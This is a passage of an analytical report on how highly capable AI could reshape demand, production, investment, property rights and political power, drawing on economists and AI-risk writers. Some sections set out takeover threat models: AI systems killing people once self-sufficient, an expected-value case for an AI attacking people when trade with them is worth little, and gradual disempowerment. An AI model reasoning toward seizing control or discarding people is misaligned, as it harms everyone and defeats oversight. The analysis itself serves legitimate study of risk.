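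Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, put this mechanism into a full model of an economy. As in the layoff trap, each firm ignores the effect of its automation on other firms' sales. Richer households save more of any extra income, so moving income from workers to owners reduces spending. Firms that expect weak sales then invest less. If governments and central banks do nothing, the economy can fall into a slump with high unemployment even as productivity rises.

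A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, which encourages firms to invest in the new machines. Workers eventually consume more than before, because output rises by more than their share of it falls. But Fornaro and Wolf identify two difficulties. At first, full employment requires wages to fall relative to prices. Workers and firms rarely agree to cut pay in dollars, so this happens through inflation. Later, after the investment boom, workers' spending is still weak, and full employment may require interest rates below zero, where central banks have little room to act. Subsidies for employing people help with both problems by reducing firms' costs and raising workers' incomes.

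Citadel Securities argues that a lasting fall in demand would require near-total replacement of workers, hardly any new investment, no response from government and unlimited growth in computing power. That list is too demanding, because the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe requires only that enough income shifts towards people who save it and that policymakers fail to respond. They don't claim that such a slump is likely, and it looks avoidable if policymakers do respond, at least in countries whose governments can borrow and spend freely.

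Investment is probably the strongest reason to doubt that demand would fall short for long during the transition. In February, Citadel Securities put spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American GDP. The extreme Anthropic scenario requires far more, about $22 trillion a year for three years. An economy trying to build that much would be short of savings rather than buyers. Demand could weaken later, once firms had built most of what they needed.

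Transfers could then fill the gap. Basic income fails in the layoff-trap model because it doesn't change what firms choose to do, but it does give people money to spend. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' incomes and most of their spending, if governments chose to pay it.

The employment data contain little sign of a collapse in demand so far. Citadel Securities reported in February that American unemployment was 4.28 per cent and that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. According to Planet Earth & Beyond, the consultancy Oxford Economics found that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". In August, however, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to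 AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

This is consistent with Falk and Tsoukalas, who say layoffs would have to be much larger before anyone could detect their effect. It is also weak evidence about highly capable AI, since firms have not yet been able to replace most of their staff with it. Data from 2026 cast more doubt on Citrini's dates than on its mechanism.

The blog post *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* objects instead to the assumption that people would still be alive to face a crisis caused by a lack of customers. It argues that in the world Citrini describes, "we probably all die", even if developers had already made such AI reliable and given it the goals they intended.

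### An economy without human buyers

In all these replies, people remain among the buyers, if only as shareholders or recipients of transfers. In the limiting case there are no human buyers, as in Scott Alexander's example of companies that make steel and mining robots for each other. Such an economy is at least arithmetically possible.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build, lasts ten years and does $20,000 worth of mining and manufacturing a year. A fleet of 100 robots produces $2 million of output a year, which is enough to build 40 more. Ten wear out, so the fleet grows by 30 per cent. Firms sell only to each other, and GDP grows explosively. If human owners consumed half of the output, the remainder would pay for only 20 new robots, and the fleet's growth would slow to 10 per cent.

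The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar economy in 1937. Everything it produced beyond what its workers needed to live on went back into production, and it grew at the highest steady rate its technology allowed. The mathematics is the same if the workers are robots that need electricity instead of food. The writer Tomas Pueyo has suggested that automation could lead to much the same kind of economy, with no household spending and investment as the only demand.

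It is harder to explain why anyone would keep investing. A human investor builds a steelworks to consume more later, or to leave wealth to someone who will. If nobody ever intended to consume anything the economy produced, the steelworks would be worth nothing to that investor except as a source of status or power. Some people do want wealth for those reasons, and Fornaro and Wolf assume that the rich do. But an economy that depended entirely on investment would still be fragile, because a firm that cut back its expansion plans would reduce its suppliers' sales and give them a reason to cut back too.

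AI systems with the goal of expanding production would not have this problem. They would buy steel because it helped them expand, whether or not any person wanted what they made. They could also be consumers. When a human population grows, the newcomers both produce and buy goods, so few people expect immigrants to leave a country short of customers. The same would hold for AI systems that earned and spent money. Today, an AI agent that buys something does so on behalf of a person or a company, so AI systems would first need to be able to hold money themselves, in law or at least in practice.

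Demand from AI systems would also change what GDP measures, because market prices depend on what buyers want. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the preferences of AI systems could set prices, so measured output could grow explosively even if people had little use for the extra goods.

For example, suppose AI systems spend $90 of every $100 in the economy, all of it on computing, and people spend the other $10 on food. If the quantity of computing doubles over a year and the quantity of food halves, output at the old prices rises from $100 to $185, and statisticians would report growth of 85 per cent even though people had half as much to eat.

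People can benefit from a product without buying it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model for free does, and so would someone who received free food and housing from the owners of automated farms and factories. People could therefore enjoy most of the gains from AI even after they stopped being important as buyers. In the robot loop, by contrast, firms sell everything they make but no person benefits.

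In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that case to its limit by imagining a society full of economic and technological marvels "with nobody there to benefit", which he calls a "Disneyland without children". He suggests that competition could produce such a society if digital minds that only worked displaced those that also enjoyed themselves, and if the most efficient workers were not conscious. He presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

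Sales figures in Bostrom's society could be the same whether or not its machines were conscious, because a machine that feels nothing can pay as much for a chip as one that enjoys using it.

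## Whether production and investment could continue without people

Firms could in principle keep trading with one another without human customers, but today they could not keep producing without human workers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She calls AI systems that could do this, together with their chips, power plants and robots, a "self-sufficient AI population". Cotra thinks today's systems clearly lack the necessary abilities.

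### The work behind a data centre

If everyone died, a data centre would run until its power failed or too much of its equipment broke, because people operate the power stations, mend the lines and replace faulty parts. Making more copies of an AI system eventually takes more chips. Miners dig up high-purity quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and other factories etch circuits into the wafers. Builders put up the data centre, and drivers and ships' crews carry materials between stages. Somebody has to pay for all this before it earns anything, and part of the money comes from household savings.

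Some of this work takes surprisingly few people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates what it would take to produce 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the 2025 output of 16,000. The factories would cover about 110 million square feet, 20 times the area of Tesla's Texas plant. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be too low. RoboFab, an existing humanoid factory, is planned to have 500 staff for 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio the new factories would need nearly 800,000. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts, the steel or the electricity.

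The supply of parts is a tighter limit at first. A humanoid robot's joints need precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. Even if no other industry got any reducers, the world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Mining is also limited by the quality of the available ore, as Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. The ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 per cent, which would take more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper.

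Chip factories depend on what their workers know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how hard that knowledge would be to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle particular machines, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a capable enough system could also relearn it by trial and error. This is a good answer for chip factories, where profits are huge, but a weaker one for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where her argument relies on general-purpose robots.

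Lee also points out that the last human tasks are spread all over the world. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone there would still have to do the other 1 per cent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) gives a formula that supports his point. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job consists of τ essential tasks drawn at random, the chance that the job still needs a person is 1 − β^τ. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, 41 per cent of five-task jobs still need someone. With 99 per cent automated, about 5 per cent do. The real share would be lower if the tasks machines can't do were concentrated in a few occupations.

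### Machines that build machines

Robots that could build and maintain robots, power plants and chip factories would end production's physical dependence on people. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop in which robots mine the materials for chips, build the chip factories and run them to make chips for training better AI, which designs better robots.

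A fleet of machines can sustain itself if it builds new ones at least as fast as the old ones wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of the two rates. If 100 robots build 8 new ones a year while 10 wear out, the ratio is 0.8, and the fleet shrinks unless people add to it. If they build 12, the ratio is 1.2 and the fleet grows. The ratio can rise with the size of the fleet, for instance if only a large fleet can support specialised repair shops. A fleet would then have to reach a critical size before it could grow without help.

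The doubling time is how long the stock takes to become twice as large. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year,

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

and, with all figures per year,

g = (share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines) − share that wears out

For the fleet of $50,000 robots in the previous section, g is 1 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the fleet doubles in 2.6 years, or in 7.3 years if people consume half the output. If the robots cost half as much but were equally productive, g would be 0.7 and the fleet would double in 1.3 years.

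Published estimates of the payback time for a single robot are much shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, puts the return on a $100,000 humanoid at 200 per cent a year, so it would pay for itself in about six months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Both calculations use today's wages, which robots would push down as they multiplied. Robots also can't build more robots without steelworks, factories and power stations, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

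Binder therefore calculates the rate for a whole economy. He uses American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. He replaces all the workers with robots and computing power and finds the fastest rate at which every industry could expand together. He keeps technology as it was in 2017, apart from the AI and robots. His estimates allow for costlier mining and construction delays.

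| Assumptions | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories at emergency rates | 1.2 years | 80% |
| All output reinvested, factories never stop | 9 months | 160% |
| Some output consumed, factories at emergency rates | 2.2 years | 38% |
| Some output consumed, factories never stop | 1.2 years | 77% |

Even the slowest of these would count as explosive growth. Binder says the one-year figure is in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lets producers choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best methods of any period since 1947, and the doubling time drops to four to eight months.

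The estimates are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy mainly makes services and consumer goods, and Binder expects the shift to heavy industry to take several years. Electricity would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift as a small automated sector that reinvests everything it earns and also receives a share of GDP each year. A larger share makes the first doubling happen sooner but does not change the eventual growth rate.

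Slow construction matters more as growth speeds up. If an economy doubles every ten months, money tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could have more than quadrupled elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. Mining matters less than the copper figures suggest, because it accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

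Chips may be the most serious omission. A reader of Part 1 objected that nobody knows whether more spending can quickly expand such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. But a shortage of even a cheap component can delay everything that depends on it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, each industry's payback time (how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself) limits the growth of the whole economy.

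Binder also considers what happens if people must still do a few tasks. If they must do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, which is the limit for fixed proportions in the weak-link argument. This assumes that people who lose other jobs can do the remaining work and will move to where it is, which may be optimistic if, for example, accountants would have to become miners in Chile. Even so, production could grow a great deal while still depending on people for a few tasks.

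### When automation pays for itself

Robots that could build everything would still need finance until they earned enough to pay for more robots. Edhan and Hellman, whose draft is dated October 2026, ask when automation could continue without any savings from wages. Their model has workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of "artificial labour", meaning AI that does people's work but that investors can build and own like a machine. Each group saves a fixed share of its income. The breakaway surplus is

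B = σ_K × Y_K + σ_Λ × Y_Λ − T

Y_K and Y_Λ are the incomes from capital and artificial labour, and σ_K and σ_Λ are the shares of those incomes that the owners save. T is the cost of maintaining the machines and AI, plus the cost of automating more tasks at a given pace. Automation funds itself when B is zero or more, a condition that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

Before that point, automation can cut workers' wages and so reduce the savings that fund it. In this invented example, workers save 20 per cent of their income and both kinds of owner save 30 per cent.

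| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $60 | $110 |
| Workers' savings | $12 | $8 | $4 |
| Owners' savings | $12 | $18 | $33 |
| Cost of continuing automation | $20 | $28 | $30 |
| Breakaway surplus | −$8 | −$10 | +$3 |

In the early period, owners can't cover the cost alone, but total savings of $24 are enough. In the middle period, total savings are $26 and the cost is $28, so automation has to slow down or be funded from elsewhere. If workers had still been saving $12, total savings would have been $30, enough to cover the cost. The economy could fund itself in the late period, but it may take a long time to reach that point.

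The stall in this example occurs only if the cost rises, because moving a dollar from workers to owners increases total savings. If workers saved a larger share of their income than owners, the loss of wages alone would reduce total savings, much as in the model by Benzell and his co-authors.

Automation plausibly becomes more expensive as it spreads. In one version of Edhan and Hellman's model, automating another 1 per cent of all tasks costs five times as much when 90 per cent are already automated as when 50 per cent are. Breakaway then lasts only if each further step of automation adds at least as much to owners' savings as to costs.

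One step of automation can pay for the next even if it makes the economy poorer. Suppose that a step reduces output in the late economy from $130 to $128 but raises owners' income from $110 to $116. Owners then save $1.80 more, which they can invest in the next step. Edhan and Hellman show that owners could afford such steps, but they don't explain why owners would want to take them, because they treat the pace of automation as given.

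The paper is theoretical and gives no date for breakaway, but the extreme Anthropic scenario allows a rough check. Owners' income in 2030 would be about $24 trillion, and the extra capital would cost about $22 trillion a year on top of normal investment. Owners would have to save nearly all their income, so automation at that speed would still need savings from workers or from abroad. Slower automation could reach breakaway much sooner, even while people still did many of the tasks. Investors might also move away from workers' savings before they had to. In the model, they can start while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to fall and a sudden change of funding is expensive.

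### Whether AI would keep people because it needed them

An AI system that had to keep running to achieve its goals would have a reason not to kill the people who kept it running. Cotra accepts this, and says that AI systems that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". AI systems would lose this reason once they no longer depended on people, and companies are likely to end that dependence for ordinary commercial reasons. Cotra expects AI developers and chip makers to race to automate their own production as soon as they can.

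An AI's need for workers is also a weak reason for it to preserve human society. Lee describes a world in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human hands. Cotra suggests AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for some physical tasks. People who survived on those terms would not be able to collect the gains from AI. A system that overestimated its independence, or had no goals beyond its current task, might not be restrained by its need for people at all.

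An AI that no longer needed people might still gain from trading with them. This follows from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or use a robot to make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one program or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 programs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes one repair for the AI in exchange for four programs, the AI gives up four programs instead of 10, and the person ends the hour with four programs instead of one.

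Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a blog post by the economist Noah Smith, argues that this could give people well-paid work however good AI becomes. A reader objected that AI will keep getting cheaper. Smith replied that what matters is opportunity cost, meaning what the AI gives up to do a task. He is right, because if the AI became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 10 programs to do one repair, and the same trade would still be worthwhile.

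But Smith himself says his argument holds only if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people in the same way, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. If the AI can instead add robots and chips until an extra repair means giving up only two programs, it has no reason to give a person more than two programs for that repair. Machines that reproduce themselves would tend to remove the scarcity that makes human work valuable.

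Even if AI remains scarce, people need land and energy to live. In the example, someone who makes eight repairs a day saves the AI at most 80 programs a day. If the land and energy supporting that person could instead run machines that write 200 programs a day, an AI that controlled these resources would gain at least 120 programs a day by using them for machines. Trade benefits both sides while the person is there, but it gives the AI no reason to leave the land to the person.

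The problem could arise in a free market, without violence or theft. Food and housing would cost about as much as their land and energy could earn in other uses, which is 200 programs a day in the example, while wages could not exceed 80. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches the same conclusion for an economy ultimately limited by land and energy. Its author guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People with other income could still live well.

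*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares people with horses. People still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guarantees that there will be as many jobs as people who want them. Smith's restrictions on data centres could protect people, but the protection would then come from whoever enforced the restrictions. An AI might also keep people because it cared about them, but then their usefulness as trading partners would not be the reason they survived.

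### How long each dependence could last

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He bases this on machines such as pavement delivery robots, which worked well six years ago and are still not everywhere.

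Robot production gives a rough check on these dates. If robots become useful enough to set off a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Lee thinks fully replacing human workers would take 100 million to a billion robots. If output doubled every year after 2030, the total built would pass 100 million between 2033 and 2036 and a billion between 2036 and 2039. Cotra's ten-year timeline is therefore possible but leaves little room for delay. A later breakthrough in robotics would push all these dates back.

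The number of robots needed could be lower if they work all night, but would be higher if they break down every week. Cotra also considers superintelligent AI designing tiny self-replicating machines, which would bypass robot factories. Production figures are little help in estimating how soon that could happen. If production depends on robots instead, it will probably require human manual labor well into the 2030s and could easily require it past 2040. Human expertise is likely to become unnecessary sooner, since an AI that knew enough could direct unskilled workers.

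Investment could stop depending on workers' savings before full automation if owners saved heavily and automation advanced slowly. A very fast build-out would need those savings for longer. It is harder to say when dependence on trade would end, but it could fade quickly once machines started to reproduce. A machine workforce that began at a thousandth the size of the human one and doubled every year would overtake it in ten years. Unless the law limited its growth, people would by then have little to sell that machines could not supply more cheaply, and most people would live on what they owned or what others gave them.

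## Whether owners could collect: law, political power and asset prices

People can live on what they own only while others honour their ownership. A share is a claim on part of a company's profits, a bond is a borrower's promise to pay fixed sums, and a state pension is a government's promise to pay out some of the tax it collects. Highly capable AI could make some of these claims far more valuable and others worthless.

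### What a claim pays in four futures

Suppose someone owns a share, a bond and a pension that each pay $100 this year. The share's dividends keep pace with the economy. The bond pays $100 every year, adjusted for inflation. The pension is a fixed fraction of tax revenue, which also keeps pace with the economy. The table shows what each would pay in ten years, at today's prices.

| | Share | Bond | Pension |
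|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth (2% a year) | $122 | $100 | $122 |
| Very fast growth (30% a year), stable law | $1,379 | $100 | $1,379 |
| Very fast growth, ownership overturned | $0 | $0 or $100 | $0 to more than $1,379 |
| Extinction | Nobody to pay | Nobody to pay | Nobody to pay |

Under very fast growth the bond pays in full, but average incomes rise almost 14-fold, so other people can outbid the bondholder for anything scarce, such as land. The share's $1,379 is an average, and a company whose product AI can make for almost nothing might go bankrupt during the boom.

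The outcomes in the third row depend on who does the overturning. If an elected government seizes the AI companies and leaves other laws alone, shareholders lose everything, bondholders may still get their $100, and pensioners could gain because the state now collects profits as well as taxes. A military government or an AI system that took control might cancel all three claims. The Bolsheviks came close to this in 1918, when they nationalised large companies and repudiated the tsar's debts. Foreigners who had lent to the old government got nothing, even though Russia's factories were still standing.

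Someone choosing between these claims can ignore the last row, because no claim does better than another after an extinction. The third row does affect the choice, so a purely selfish investor has a reason to study the risk of expropriation and to spread money across different kinds of claim, but no such reason to study the risk of extinction.

### What AI developers have told investors

OpenAI used to warn investors about this uncertainty. In the operating agreement of its for-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, it advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure "what role money will play" once AGI existed. OpenAI did not specify whether money might matter less because most goods had become very cheap or because nobody honoured the old claims to it. It also told investors that its mission took precedence over profit and that it might never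 make any. Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected to happen.

OpenAI also limited what investors could receive. Under its 2019 rules, the first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI later said that this arrangement suited a world with one dominant developer but not one with many. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, all its investors have held ordinary stock since October 2025. The page does not include the old warning.

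The change makes very fast growth more valuable to investors, because their returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years (about 17 per cent a year). But owning ordinary stock doesn't make it easier to know what money will be worth after AGI, so the old warning applies to the new shares too.

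OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic went ahead and published its prospectus on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages described risks, and that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When SpaceX listed in June, about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus described risks. Reuters found that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

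Most of the disclosures concern milder problems. Anthropic warns that a serious accident with any developer's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its shareholders therefore depend partly on how careful its competitors are. Anthropic also mentions taxes specifically on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In these cases shareholders keep their shares, but a change in the law reduces what they receive.

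In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The complaint seems fair, although the document's format probably explains some of this. Risk disclosures list ways shareholders might lose money, and extinction doesn't fit easily among ordinary business risks such as staff turnover.

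Buyers of the shares also get very little control over how much risk the company takes. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, which it must honour even if nothing is left for shareholders. Shareholders could therefore do badly even if growth is ordinary and the law stays the same.

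### States and firms that no longer need workers

Governments could also stop serving their citizens' interests without any seizure or coup. The argument that they would is known as the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave most of their people poor. A government funded by oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and highly capable AI could put every government in that position.

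Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by $40,000 in present value. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets $12,000 back, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI reduces the rise in earnings to $5,000, the government gets back only $1,500. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school and spend the money on data centres.

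Firms face a similar calculation. A consultancy trains junior analysts partly because some of them will become its senior staff, and it pays them well because they could leave for a rival. Neither reason would hold if AI did both the junior and the senior work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment".

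Governments need votes as well as revenue, so a welfare state can look after tens of millions of people who no longer work. Social Security and Medicare mainly support retired Americans. A government that cared only about revenue would have abolished both programmes, but any party that tried would lose the next election.

However, workers pay for most of this, and they support it partly because they expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, the money would have to come from the owners of capital. Corporate taxes supplied only 6.5 per cent of American government revenue in 2022, and 11.5 per cent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A few AI companies might end up paying for most public services, which would tend to give them influence over governments.

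Oil has made Norway's government rich without leading it to neglect its citizens. The government saves the oil revenue in a national fund and provides some of the best public services in the world. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Both places had elections and working courts before the oil money arrived, so voters could insist on a share. These cases are good evidence that institutions can prevent the resource curse, but weaker evidence about highly capable AI, because most Norwegian adults still have jobs, pay taxes and could bring the country to a halt by striking.

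Even autocracies with similar resource income can differ in how much their people benefit. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers put their own survival first and provide welfare when they see a threat to that survival. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over.

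This comparison counts against the idea that resource wealth always leads to neglect, but it is not very reassuring about AI. If generosity depends on the threat of revolt, rulers with automated police and soldiers would have less need to be generous. Elections protect people better if governments still hold them honestly and obey the results. The intelligence curse is therefore a serious danger for countries that are already autocratic, and a more distant one for established democracies. A democracy could reduce the danger further by giving citizens legal claims on AI profits while they still have bargaining power as workers.

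### Gradual disempowerment

In the intelligence curse, rulers and executives respond to new incentives. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that people could lose control of the economy even if nobody in charge wanted that to happen. They say people keep the economy serving human needs partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly as a by-product of the economy's reliance on their work. People buy about 70 per cent of what the American economy produces, mainly with money they earn by working. In the paper's example, firms make coffee because people with wages want it.

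AI would weaken both strikes and boycotts. Strikes don't work if the employer can use AI instead of workers, and boycotts don't work if households account for only a small part of sales. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will be slower than its rivals, so competition pushes even reluctant managers to hand decisions over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that do this to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

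They describe two possible outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all income and AI systems with 10 per cent. If people's income grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 30 per cent, people's income is 81 per cent higher after 20 years, but their share of the total has dropped to about 8 per cent. People might not notice a problem until they wanted something that the AI systems, with the other 92 per cent of income, were paying to prevent.

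In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. This could happen through the competition for land and energy described in the previous section, or because markets stop maintaining things only people use. For example, the operator of a port that handles mostly computer parts might no longer find it worthwhile to keep refrigerated storage for food. Entertainment could be free and unlimited at the same time, which would make the economy appear to serve people well.

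The main objection to all this is that if people own the AI systems, the income belongs to them, and they can spend it on food and ports. Owners can collect income from a business without understanding how it works. Millions of savers could not name half the companies in their index funds, but they still receive dividends because the law requires directors and fund managers to act on their behalf.

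Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some may effectively own themselves. This has some force because a saver with an index fund relies on auditors and judges who can follow what a company does. If only AI systems could follow it, owners would have to trust them to report honestly. AI auditors with no ties to the companies might solve that problem, and the paper doesn't show that they would fail. It also gives no probabilities, and its economic argument has no model of how much human ownership is enough. But it identifies a real weakness in relying on property rights, which is that the people who enforce them have so far been people the economy needed.

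### Legal rights for AI systems

If AI systems might one day be strong enough to ignore human property rights, one response is to give them property of their own. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, anyone who owns an AI system may shut it down or retrain it. They argue that a system whose goals differ from people's therefore gains nothing lasting from cooperating, since people can take whatever it earns. It has a reason to strike first, and because people know this, they do too.

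Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Both sides could then gain from many small trades over a long period, and a system that attacked would lose its future trades. In a hypothetical case, an attack has a 60 per cent chance of winning assets worth $100 billion, so its expected value is $60 billion. If trade with people earns the system $10 billion a year, permanent peace is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent, so attacking would be a mistake.

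But this peace depends on people having something to sell. If trade with them brings in only $2 billion a year, peace is worth $40 billion, less than the attack is worth. The value of trading with people could fall like this as machines learn to do more of what people do. AI systems might still keep courts to protect themselves from each other, but those courts would not have to protect people. In the nineteenth century, for example, American courts enforced contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native Americans.

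The proposal therefore looks most useful while AI systems are powerful but still rely on human workers, owners or officials. It also has a drawback in that period, because AI systems that can own property can save and reinvest, which is how people's share of income fell to 8 per cent in the example of relative disempowerment.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors have strong reasons to estimate how likely these outcomes are, so asset prices might contain useful information. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the best indicator is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People have little reason to save if they expect to be ten times richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation makes people want to lend less and borrow more, so interest rates should rise before either outcome occurs.

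In the standard model of saving, the real interest rate is approximately

r = ρ + δ + θ × g

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. θ is risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, growth is 2 per cent, θ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the rate is about 3 per cent. When several futures are possible, the calculation averages the value of an extra dollar across them. The table gives the rate on a ten-year loan under four beliefs about the coming decade.

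| Belief | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year for certain | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of 30% growth a year, otherwise 2% | 5.1% |
| 20% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 5.3% |
| 20% chance of each, otherwise 2% growth | 8.1% |

The second and third rates are nearly the same. After ten years of 30 per cent annual growth, an extra dollar is worth about 7 per cent as much to people as it is today, and after an extinction it is worth nothing. A lender who expects either outcome therefore wants a higher rate. High interest rates could show that investors expect something drastic, but not whether they expect it to be good or bad.

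Share prices are less informative, because fast growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. With θ equal to 1, the two effects cancel out. A stock market that pays $100 a year in dividends is worth $10,000 whether growth is 2 per cent and the interest rate is about 3 per cent, or growth is 30 per cent and the rate is about 31 per cent. This applies to the market as a whole, but a single company's shares can still rise sharply if investors expect it to take profits from the others.

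Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with survey data from many countries, which show that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In a January 2023 essay, they argued that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was nearer, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, the average and median responses were both negative. Yields fell on ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds and on corporate bonds, mostly at long maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

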